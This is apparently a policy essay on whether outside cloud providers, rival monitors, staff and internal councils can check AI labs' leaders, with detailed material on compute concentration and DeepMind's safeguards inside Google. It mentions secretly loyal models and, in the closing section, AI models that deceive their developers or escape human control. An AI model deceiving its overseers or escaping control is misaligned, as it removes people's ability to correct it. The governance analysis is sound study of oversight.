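Suppose the firm instead adds an outside monitor that notices a case with probability only 0.4 but reports what it notices with probability 0.8. Alone, this monitor would report 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of cases. If the two monitors act independently, the chance that neither reports a case is 0.73 × 0.68, or about 0.50, so the chance that at least one does is also about 0.50.

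Other assumptions give different results:

| Monitors | Assumption | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| One internal | As above | 0.27 |
| Two internal | The same boss silences both together | 0.297 |
| One internal, one outside | As above | 0.50 |
| Two internal | Each is free to speak independently of the other | 0.47 |
| One internal, one outside | The outsider reports only 0.1 of what it notices, for fear of losing a customer | 0.299 |
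| One internal, one outside | The outsider notices only 0.04 of cases | 0.293 |
| One internal | The monitor is free to report with a probability of 0.8 | 0.72 |

The outside monitor is a better addition than the silenced internal one only if it would report more than about 3.7% of cases. A cloud company might not reach even that low rate in the most serious case, where the lab is training a secretly loyal model, because the company's chance of noticing could be close to zero.

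The combined chance is 0.50 only if the two monitors' failures are unrelated. If the internal monitor reported only cases that the outsider would report anyway, the combined chance would be 0.32.

The employer could also set two corruptible supervisors against each other, as *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) shows. Suppose the agent would lose 100 if the truth came out, so it can offer each supervisor a bribe of up to 50. The employer promises 60 to a supervisor who exposes the other's lie and imposes a penalty worth 60 on the liar. If one supervisor lies, the other gains more by telling the truth, because the reward of 60 exceeds the bribe. If one tells the truth, the other would lose at least 10 by lying, because the penalty also exceeds the bribe. Both therefore do better to report honestly.

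The scheme works only if the supervisors cannot communicate, and collusion becomes more likely if they face the same choice repeatedly. Colleagues in one company can talk to each other and often work together for years. The scheme also needs someone above the agent to want the truth and control the rewards.

### What a parent can do better than a cloud company

The low chance of a report in the invented example comes from the assumption that the head of the lab can silence the internal monitor. A large parent company can avoid this by placing the monitor in another division, such as the one that runs the data centres, whose managers have less to fear from the lab's leaders. If that monitor had a 0.8 probability of being free to report, the chance of a report would be 0.72. Any probability of at least 0.56 would put the chance of a report above the 0.50 for the internal and outside monitors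 together.

A parent company can also respond to a report more precisely than a cloud company can. Hart and Moore argue that the owner of a firm can dismiss individual workers, whereas a customer who dislikes their work can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Likewise, a cloud company that objects to a lab's chief executive can only cut off the lab, which also harms innocent staff and users and loses the cloud company revenue. Alphabet could dismiss the head of DeepMind and keep the lab running. That would do Alphabet less harm, so the threat is more believable.

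Competition for chips gives other divisions a reason to watch the lab. Google's cloud business, consumer products and researchers all draw on the same supply, and a manager who is short of chips may ask what DeepMind is doing with its share. Such questions would expose a very large secret project more easily than a 90-day run on 60,000 H100 chips, which would take only a small part of DeepMind's compute.

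Alphabet and Meta are listed companies with audited accounts, but their auditors are unlikely to notice such a run. It would take about 130 million chip-hours, worth some $174 million at Epoch AI's estimated price of $1.34 per chip-hour. Alphabet spent nearly a hundred times as much in 2025 on the budget item that is mostly shared AI research. The company already owns the chips, so the run might not involve a purchase for an auditor to question. If a lab rented the same chips, a second company would at least have a record of the hours.

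Employees are probably a stronger protection, because training a frontier model takes the cooperation of many people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 people know enough to recognise misuse and that each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If fear of the same boss keeps them all quiet together, the chance is much lower.

If automation cut the number of such people from 50 to five, the chance of a report would fall to 10%. Forethought describes an extreme version, in which a small group uses AI systems to develop autonomous weapons with no human workers who might raise the alarm. An independent lab could automate its research in the same way, but its compute provider would still employ people the lab's leaders could not replace.

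### When the controller misuses the compute

A parent company can have its lab inspected, replace the lab's head and give the lab's chips to another team. Whoever controls the parent ultimately holds these powers, so none of them restrains that controller.

Much of the economic work on collusion leaves this case out because it deals with how people lower down might hide the truth from a person at the top who wants it. Vafaï (2015), in *La collusion dans les firmes*, adds the possibility that the principal and the supervisor collude against the agent. In that model, a firm does best to deter this kind of collusion as well as the usual kind. Tirole had also recognised the danger, giving the example of a conscript army, where officers deal with one another for much longer than with any conscript. At an integrated developer, collusion at the top could harm outside shareholders and the public,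 among others, who do not see the usage records.

The invented example changes if the controller is the one misusing the compute and a report counts only when it reaches someone able to act. Internal reports go up to the controller, so the 0.27 falls to zero unless an employee takes the matter to the board or outside the firm. Adding a second internal monitor doesn't help, and neither does moving the monitor to another division, since the controller runs that division too. Kofman and Lawarree's scheme of rewards and penalties also fails, because the controller would hand them out. The outside monitor's 0.32 stays the same if that monitor is a compute owner with a contractual right to cut off service, because the controller cannot dismiss the supplier's managers.

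Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but points out that no leader can single-handedly remove government oversight. An outside compute owner would have a similar advantage over an internal committee, because the person who controls the company could abolish the committee unless the law or the company's own rules protected it. This advantage is only potential, since no cloud company is known to have acted as a check on an AI developer in this way.

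Integration can therefore leave lab insiders under closer supervision than the leaders of an independent lab, but whoever controls the firm faces no outside supplier that could refuse to provide compute. Checks are weakest where one person holds most of the firm's votes and also directs the lab, because nobody above the lab then has a separate reason to question what it does.

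## Does relying on outside clouds spread power or gather it in a few companies?

If the public depends on a cloud company's power to cut off a lab for protection from the lab's leaders, it has to trust the cloud company. Microsoft could refuse to serve OpenAI, but no outside cloud company has that power over Microsoft. Microsoft also has far more money, staff and government customers than any lab it hosts.

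A cloud company that can refuse to serve a lab may also be able to use that power to give the lab orders. If the lab has nowhere else to go, the cloud company can threaten to end the lease unless it gets early access to a model or a change in how the model behaves. In the worst case, one person still controls a very powerful AI system, but that person runs the cloud company instead of the lab.

Several of the companies that rent out computing power also develop their own AI. Google and SpaceX, for example, both rent chips to Anthropic. Keeping labs dependent on such companies could therefore strengthen the developers that already lack an outside check.

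### How concentrated is ownership?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Another Epoch AI post puts the share lower, at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The data do not cover every owner. The trend may also have slowed because, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia said customers other than these five led its growth in the quarter to January 2026.

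Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with five equal firms scores 2,000.

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate for each of the five. The table shows each estimate as a share of a world total of 20 million H100e.

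| Owner | Millions of H100e | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | Just over 1.0 | 5.0% | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 | 71.25% | 1,239 |

The remaining 28.75% adds little to the index. SpaceX's two Colossus sites contribute about 8 points, which brings it to roughly 1,250. Even if the rest belonged to a few firms as large as Oracle, the index would be only about 1,380.

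The Department of Justice considers a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and highly concentrated if it scores higher. Under *Guideline 1*, US authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of the market. The 30% figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court ruling. The index thresholds date from 1982. The authorities raised them in 2010 and restored them in the 2023 guidelines, which still shape how they review mergers, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

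If Microsoft bought Amazon, merging the second and third largest owners of AI compute, the index would rise by 2 × 17.5 × 12.5, or about 438 points, to around 1,685. The combined firm would own just under 30% of the world's AI compute. On these rounded figures, the merger would fall just short of both presumptions. The authorities would surely still object, because they would look at the market for cloud services rather than at all owners of AI chips.

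### Why a moderate score can mislead

A lab cannot rent chips that their owner keeps for itself. Suppose half of Google's chips serve its cloud customers, Meta rents out none, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out all of theirs. If no other company rented out chips, the concentration index for rentable compute would be about 2,850. It would be about 1,370 if the 4.2 million H100e that Epoch AI does not assign to a named owner or to China all belonged to tiny rental firms. The true figure is probably between these, so the rental market could be highly concentrated even though ownership as a whole is not.

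OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, and only Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta owned that much. A hundred small providers would lower the concentration index and might keep prices down, but none of them could take over OpenAI's work if Microsoft withdrew.

The index also assumes that firms act separately. All five of these owners are American, so a single government could pressure them all. If it got them to act together, they would resemble one firm with 71% of the world's compute, and that share alone would contribute more than 5,000 points to the index.

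A low score would not prevent abuse either. A company with 60,000 H100s, enough for the 90-day training run described earlier, would own 0.3% of the world's AI compute and add less than a tenth of a point to the index. Spreading chips among many such companies would make each less important, but more companies could then carry out a dangerous project without anyone's permission.

### Which owners are independent of the labs they serve?

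A cloud company with a financial stake in a lab loses money by cutting it off, while one that runs its own lab may gain by cutting off a competitor. Both can still refuse service, but both have their own interests at stake in that decision.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the four largest hyperscalers all have divisions working on large general-purpose models, while Oracle mainly rents out its AI chips.

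| Owner | Share of world AI compute | Trains large models itself | Known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | Yes | Anthropic |
| Microsoft | 17.5% | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Amazon | 12.5% | Yes | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Meta | 11% | Yes | None |
| Oracle | 5% | No | None |
| SpaceX | 3% | Yes | None |
| CoreWeave | No estimate | No | None |

Owners that train large models hold 69% of the world's compute. Of the remaining 31%, Chinese companies own about 5% and Oracle another 5%. The rest belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not list separately, including some that use their chips themselves.

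Few of the labs' suppliers pass this test. Among the companies OpenAI rents from, Oracle and CoreWeave pass, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon do not. Anthropic's largest suppliers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all train models that compete with Claude. Anthropic added CoreWeave only in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Even these independent suppliers have reasons to please a lab. OpenAI received shares in CoreWeave as part of a 2025 contract, which made it a part owner of its supplier. Oracle has built much of its AI business around OpenAI's orders and would struggle to replace them quickly.

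### What the cloud companies' investments bought

The most detailed official account of these ties is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main US competition authorities. In January 2024 the commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about three partnerships. By the time of the report, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

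Much of this money returned to the investors, because the labs promised to spend billions of dollars on their investors' clouds. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it risked little by building for its partner, since it could resell the capacity or use it itself. That makes a threat to cut off a lab more believable, at least while chips are scarce, although the cloud company's shares in the lab would lose value if it followed through.

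The cloud companies' formal powers over the labs were modest and varied. Public reporting indicated that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one partnership gave the cloud company the right to advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab. The public version of the report omits many names, so readers often cannot tell which company had which right.

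Several contracts also restricted the lab's dealings with other cloud companies. In at least one case, a lab could not release a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud. Such a clause guarantees an outsider access once a model is ready for sale, but not during the months when only the lab's own staff use it.

The cloud companies obtained much more information than an ordinary provider has. Several partnerships gave them access to some of the lab's core technology, sometimes with rights to test or sell it. FTC staff found that they also had access to model specifications, development methods and confidential financial figures. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, and one firm called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

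An investor with these rights could notice more than a landlord who sees only power use and billing records. An embedded engineer, for example, might hear about an undeclared training run or an executive's private copy of a model. But the cloud companies wanted the information for commercial purposes. One called its partnership a "bridge" to use until its own model was competitive.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI weakens the argument that a cloud company needs an AI lab as much as the lab needs its chips. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft could carry on OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". An agreement in October 2025 extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

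The FTC staff said the partnerships could have effects worth watching, such as cloud companies limiting other developers' access to chips and labs finding it harder to change suppliers. They did not conclude that the partnerships were illegal or had harmed competition.

### When cloud companies have cut off customers

Cloud companies have cut off customers, though no known case involves a frontier lab. On January 9, 2021, three days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, that it would suspend the company's hosting the next day. Amazon said Parler could not reliably remove posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about five weeks before returning with another host.

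Microsoft acted more narrowly in 2025. That August, *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence of storage and AI use that supported parts of the reporting. In September it disabled some of the unit's services. By then the unit had moved the data elsewhere, according to *The Guardian*, whose sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud.

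In this case, Microsoft's records helped confirm an accusation, but the company had not raised the alarm itself. Three months before the exposé, it had announced that an earlier review found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. A secret project inside an AI lab might never lead to a public accusation that would prompt its cloud provider to investigate.

Governments can influence these decisions too. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in December 2010 shortly after staff of US Senator Joe Lieberman asked about it, though Amazon denied that this was the reason. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

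In each case the provider decided first, and courts became involved only afterwards, if at all. People who approve of one decision may well object to another made with the same power. These customers were also small compared with the companies that cut them off. Amazon would find it much harder to suspend Anthropic, which has promised it $110 billion.

### Critics of concentration and defenders of scale

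Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argue in *Computational Power and AI* (2023) that scarce compute makes smaller developers depend on a few cloud companies, which can then influence who builds AI and on what terms. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman examine the whole chain of production, from chips and clouds to models and applications, and find concentration at several layers. They worry about political power as well as prices. Their remedies include rules that make cloud companies treat customers equally, publicly owned computing and forced separation of businesses.

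Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek reach a more mixed conclusion in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). A frontier model is very expensive to train but comparatively cheap to supply to each additional customer, so one developer may be able to serve the whole market more cheaply than several could, which economists call a natural monopoly. Breaking up such a firm could waste money by making each successor pay the training cost again. Vipra and Korinek would instead stop the firm from extending its monopoly into other businesses and have regulators set standards for quality and safety. They expected strong competition among models behind the frontier.

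That argument concerns models, and it applies less well to clouds, where each new customer needs more chips. Cloud companies still gain from size, since they buy in bulk and can spread the cost of security and specialised engineering. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reports that customers told it Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds brought them real benefits.

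Some AI governance researchers see another advantage in concentration. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, observes that governments can oversee AI more easily if only a few companies make and own the chips it needs. Ten large data-centre owners are easier to inspect than a thousand small ones. The paper also warns that governing AI through compute could itself concentrate power.

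Competition authorities have moved towards the critics' view, though slowly. In July 2025 the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in British cloud services, with up to 40% of customer spending each. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both firms "strategic market status", which would let the authority impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose voluntary steps instead. Amazon and Microsoft agreed to lower the fees for moving data between clouds and to waive them for customers switching provider. Kirkwood (2026) describes a debate over whether this was enough, given the inquiry's advice.

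In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers", which have extra duties under EU law (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Neither cloud met the law's numerical thresholds, but the Commission considered them important gateways between businesses and their customers. According to The Next Web (2026), it also cited the influence of the firms' AI tools and partnerships on customers' choice of cloud. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wanted Google's cloud investigated too, because Google can combine it with its search, video and AI businesses.

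The companies dispute much of this. A Microsoft spokesperson says the industry has "never been so dynamic and competitive" and complains that the British recommendations left out Google (ITPro, *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*). Amazon told the EU that the proposed rules would damage European competitiveness. The law firm Steptoe notes that no single supplier has a monopoly on cloud computing. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican member of the FTC, dissented in part from its staff report and stressed what AI could do for innovation and economic growth (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

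These disputes are mostly about prices and choice, and the remedies do not always help with the misuse of AI. Making it cheaper to switch providers protects a lab from a cloud company that abuses its market power, but it also helps a lab with something to hide leave one that asks questions.

### Are two powerful firms safer than one?

Defenders of the outside check can accept that cloud companies are powerful and still argue that getting two leaders to agree to a plan is harder than getting one. Suppose the leader of a lab and the leader of a cloud company each have a 10% chance of being willing to misuse AI to seize power (the numbers are invented). If one person runs both businesses, the chance of an attempt is 10%. If the businesses have separate leaders who decide independently, and the plan needs both of them, the chance falls to 1%.

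That result depends on the assumptions. If a cloud company with a stake in the lab goes along with the lab's leader 80% of the time, the chance that both take part is 8%, so separating the two companies achieves little. If either leader could carry out the plan alone, the chance that at least one tries is 19%, which is worse than with a single firm.

Separation therefore helps most when each side lacks something the other has. A cloud company that owns chips but has no frontier model cannot run an AI workforce with the chips alone. It would have to steal the lab's model, license one or build its own, and any of these would involve more people. Oracle and CoreWeave are the closest examples. Google has both the chips (five million H100e) and a frontier model, Gemini. Microsoft and Amazon have less advanced labs, but they also run their partners' models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI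 points out that OpenAI does not have operational control over the chips that serve its models through Microsoft's cloud.

When a lab rents from several cloud companies, each has less power to command it. If Microsoft made an improper demand of OpenAI, OpenAI could move work to Oracle or Amazon. Competitors also have reasons to report one another. Microsoft's rivals told the CMA about limits on how their products could work with its business software, and in May 2026 the authority was due to open a formal investigation into that software. Rivals could report those limits because they were visible from outside, but Amazon has no way to see what Microsoft does with its own chips.

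Using several suppliers weakens the check on the lab. If Anthropic had divided its 1.19 million H100e evenly among four owners at the end of 2025 and one had refused to serve it, it would still have had about 890,000, almost fifteen times as many as the 60,000-chip training run needs. Each owner would also have seen only a quarter of the work. The owners could restore the check by sharing information and refusing together, but competitors who agree to boycott a customer may break competition law unless a statute allows it.

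When AI chips are scarce, the cloud companies that own them have more power over the labs that rent them. In late 2023, developers reported waiting months to rent them from the major clouds, and a lab that lost its supplier then could not easily have found another. The labs' growth may eventually reverse this. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. A cloud company would then have no comparable customers to replace them with and would be reluctant to refuse either.

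The objection is strongest when an integrated developer such as Google rents computing power to another lab, because the developer gains some power over the lab, which gains none in return. The case for relying on outside clouds is stronger when the cloud company has no frontier model, has no stake in the lab, and could survive losing the lab's business. The lab's leaders then need the cooperation of a firm that could not easily misuse the computing power on its own.

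Google, however, would be free from outside checks even if it rented to no one, because it would still own millions of chips, though it might have bought fewer. If Anthropic bought all its own compute, it would escape Google's influence, and there would be two developers, instead of one, that no outside compute owner could restrain.

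## How have DeepMind's safeguards held up inside Google?

No outside company can refuse Google DeepMind the chips it needs, so any limits on what Google does with the lab's work have to come from inside Google or from the law. DeepMind's founders began seeking such limits before they sold the company to Google in 2014. Their efforts, and later those of their staff, are the longest record of a lab trying to limit the company that owns its computing power.

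### Promises made at the sale

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory founded by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, in January 2014. The founders reportedly secured conditions that Google would not use their technology for military purposes and that an independent ethics board would oversee it. Google never published the names of the board's members. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, says the board met once, informally, in 2015 and nothing further came of it.

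The promise was hard to enforce because Google now owned the company it had made the promise to. The founders might have sued as the sellers, but they now worked for Google and needed its money for their research.

DeepMind's health business had a better-documented safeguard. In 2016, after criticism of its access to a London hospital trust's records on 1.6 million patients, DeepMind appointed a panel of outside reviewers, who published annual reports. DeepMind also promised to keep the patients' data separate from Google's products. In November 2018, Google took over the team behind Streams, DeepMind's app for hospitals, and the panel ended. DeepMind said that it had designed the panel for a British business and that Streams was becoming part of a global one.

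### The talks on legal independence

The founders also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended. It said the founders had proposed a structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google refused, and oversight of the lab's ethics went to a council made up mostly of senior Google executives.

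Google already held what Grossman and Hart call the residual rights over DeepMind, meaning the right to decide whatever contracts left open, and the founders had little to offer in exchange. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived a £1.1 billion debt that year. The lab also trained its models on Google's machines. Founders who resigned could have taken their reputations and perhaps some colleagues with them, but would have had to find computing power elsewhere.

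### The AI Principles

Google's staff had more success in 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published AI Principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

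That year DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, signed it too.

Staff pressure could also lead Google to remove a safeguard. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. Thousands of employees objected to one member's views on transgender people and immigration, and Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it.

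The principles left room for other government work. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel. The contract bars both companies from shutting down those services or denying them to particular government bodies, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. Google therefore gave up in advance much of its power to refuse service, which an outside check depends on. Breese also reports that Google denies its work for Israel is aimed at secret or especially sensitive military tasks involving weapons or intelligence agencies. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, without success.

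On February 4, 2025, Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. The new principles still referred to international law and human rights, but they relied mainly on a judgement that a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Google had written the original list and didn't need anyone else's consent to change it.

### The Pentagon contract

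In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop the limits in its contract on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from using its products. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept "all lawful use" of their models, and was negotiating with Google over using Gemini for classified work.

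*Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a campaign by DeepMind staff to stop Google from accepting those terms. Alex Turner was a research scientist at the lab and organised much of the campaign. The essay leaves out what was said in most private conversations, so readers cannot check his view of what particular executives did privately.

Over 250 DeepMind employees signed a petition asking Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of Gemini, to do everything possible to stop a deal without limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Turner thought that Google could withstand the loss of 100 ordinary researchers but not the loss of Dean. A larger group threatening to resign would also be easier to break up, because management could offer some members large bonuses to stay, and the others would then doubt that leaving would change anything.

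In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. *The New York Times* reported that this worried some officials, who remembered Project Maven and feared that Google might withdraw again. Microsoft filed a brief, but Google did not, although it had invested in Anthropic and rented it chips.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a counteroffer to the Pentagon. It included a review body of seven senior staff, chosen by the chief scientist, with two seats for Google Cloud. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days but could not veto it. Its power would come from publicity inside the company. If management overrode its advice, a yearly report to all AI employees would record that. Management could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing which of its findings Google had not yet acted on.

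At a lunch on March 17, Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate it. They referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who said a response would take months. Meanwhile, senior managers had been assuring staff that Google would not agree to "all lawful use".

News that Google had signed the contract came out in late April, just after more than 600 employees had asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, to reject all classified work. Google did not announce the contract internally, and Turner learned of it from a group chat. The table compares the reported terms with Turner's proposal.

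| Issue | Turner's proposal | Contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Human control over each use of force | The AI "should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight, which Turner considers non-binding |
| Surveillance | No use of bulk data to profile people who are not already under investigation, whatever their nationality | The same non-binding wording, for domestic mass surveillance |
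| Google's power to refuse | Google declines uses that fail these standards | No right to control or veto lawful government decisions |
| Checking | A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides | None reported |
| Safety filters | Not a main subject | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |

Google's internal review did stop another military project that winter. On February 11 the company dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. Turner accepts that the review made a difference, but argues that it worked because the project's purpose was obvious. Under an "all lawful use" contract, Google may never learn what the customer does with Gemini, in which case reviewers would have nothing to object to.

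Managers told staff that Google provided only access to its commercial models on standard terms, which they called "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Turner suspects that the classified version runs on servers inside a military data centre with no connection to Google. If so, Google knows less about this customer than a cloud company usually knows about a lab, and it might not even have usage records.

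### What staff can still do

Turner resigned over the contract and, when writing the essay, knew of only one other person who had done so, a director in Google's Android division. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, also resigned over its military work (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Dean left in August to start a company in which Google is investing. There is no public evidence that the contract was the reason. Turner wrote that Dean was now honouring the 2018 pledge, whatever the reason for leaving.

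Liguori also published DeepMind's employment terms, which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. This matters for oversight because former employees are among the few people who know what happens inside a lab and no longer depend on its managers. Google responded that it did not apply the restriction to former staff and had already changed its contracts for new staff, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company was considering this by December.

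DeepMind's London staff are also trying to form a union. As of December 1, 2026, they were due to vote soon on whether a union should bargain for all 1,200 employees at the office. The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that would let armed forces automate killing. Separately, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

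Even a vote in favour may not give staff a say over contracts. DeepMind argues that they could bargain only over things like hours and holiday pay. British law partly supports this argument, because a union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure has a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The organisers would have to win anything more by persuasion or by threatening to disrupt the work.

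That threat has some weight. Employees told Steinhorn that the company worries about losing researchers, whom it cannot easily replace, and that it has had no layoffs in years. They also want to organise before employers can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable. If automation reduces Google's need for them, they will lose this leverage at about the time that misuse of AI by a lab's leaders becomes more dangerous.

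Staff also have to know about a decision before they can protest it. DeepMind's employees could campaign against the Pentagon contract because newspapers had reported the negotiations. If an executive secretly trained a model to be loyal to one person, perhaps only a few dozen people would have a chance of noticing, and a petition would be of little use to them.

### The 2026 reorganisation

Google replaced DeepMind's leadership a few months after signing the contract. On August 5, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis would stop running the lab day to day. He became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge and reports directly to Pichai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).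 Hassabis said the move was his own decision, to give himself time for "the big picture".

The reported reasons were commercial. Google was months late with the most powerful version of Gemini and had lost prominent researchers to competitors and start-ups. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that splitting the lab between London and California had slowed decisions and frustrated staff in both places. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's California headquarters earlier in the year, while Hassabis stayed in London.

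None of this suggests that Google wanted to weaken DeepMind's safeguards. But any protection that depended on Hassabis running the lab became weaker when he stopped. Turner's review body would have weakened too, because Dean, who was meant to choose its members, left Google less than five months after their lunch.

Alphabet's controlling shareholders are also closer to the lab than its formal structure suggests. Sergey Brin, who together with Larry Page holds a majority of Alphabet's votes, said in June that he was deeply involved with Gemini and liked to "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team. His involvement could help him find out about misconduct by others in the lab, but it does not help anyone restrain him.

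In September, Google was due to move a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles public policy and lobbying. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports concerns inside the company that the team would lose independence and become worse at finding risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a concern about the team's access.

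In principle, moving the team to another division could also make it more independent of DeepMind's leaders. But a lobbying department is an odd choice for this, because its managers have to present the company favourably to governments and may not welcome an alarming finding about Gemini. The team also needs early access to models, and may now have to ask DeepMind for it. Whether the transfer does harm depends on what access the team keeps and whether it can take a warning to someone other than its new managers.

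### The Frontier Safety Framework

DeepMind's main written safeguard against dangerous models is its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. The framework sets critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer took precautions. One example is the ability to give substantial help with making biological weapons. DeepMind tests its models for signs that they are approaching these levels. Before releasing a model that has reached one, staff must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that their precautions have made the risk acceptable.

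The framework covers only some internal uses of DeepMind's models. Version 3, published in September 2025, extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the framework's levels for AI research and development, which concern models that could greatly speed up or automate that research. A small project by a senior executive could fall outside these reviews.

The February 2025 version of the framework named the internal bodies that would approve a response when a model reached a warning threshold, including DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. No outsider has a veto under the framework, so executives with authority over the councils can overrule them, and the people who control Alphabet can replace those executives. DeepMind also reserved some freedom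 to depart from its plan, noting that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The framework addresses different dangers from those an outside compute owner is supposed to check. The levels in version 3 covered misuse in areas such as weapons and hacking, automated AI research, and models that might escape human control. None dealt with a company leader who gives a model a secret loyalty. Tests for models that deceive their developers might reveal such a loyalty by accident, but the people running the tests would be working for that leader.

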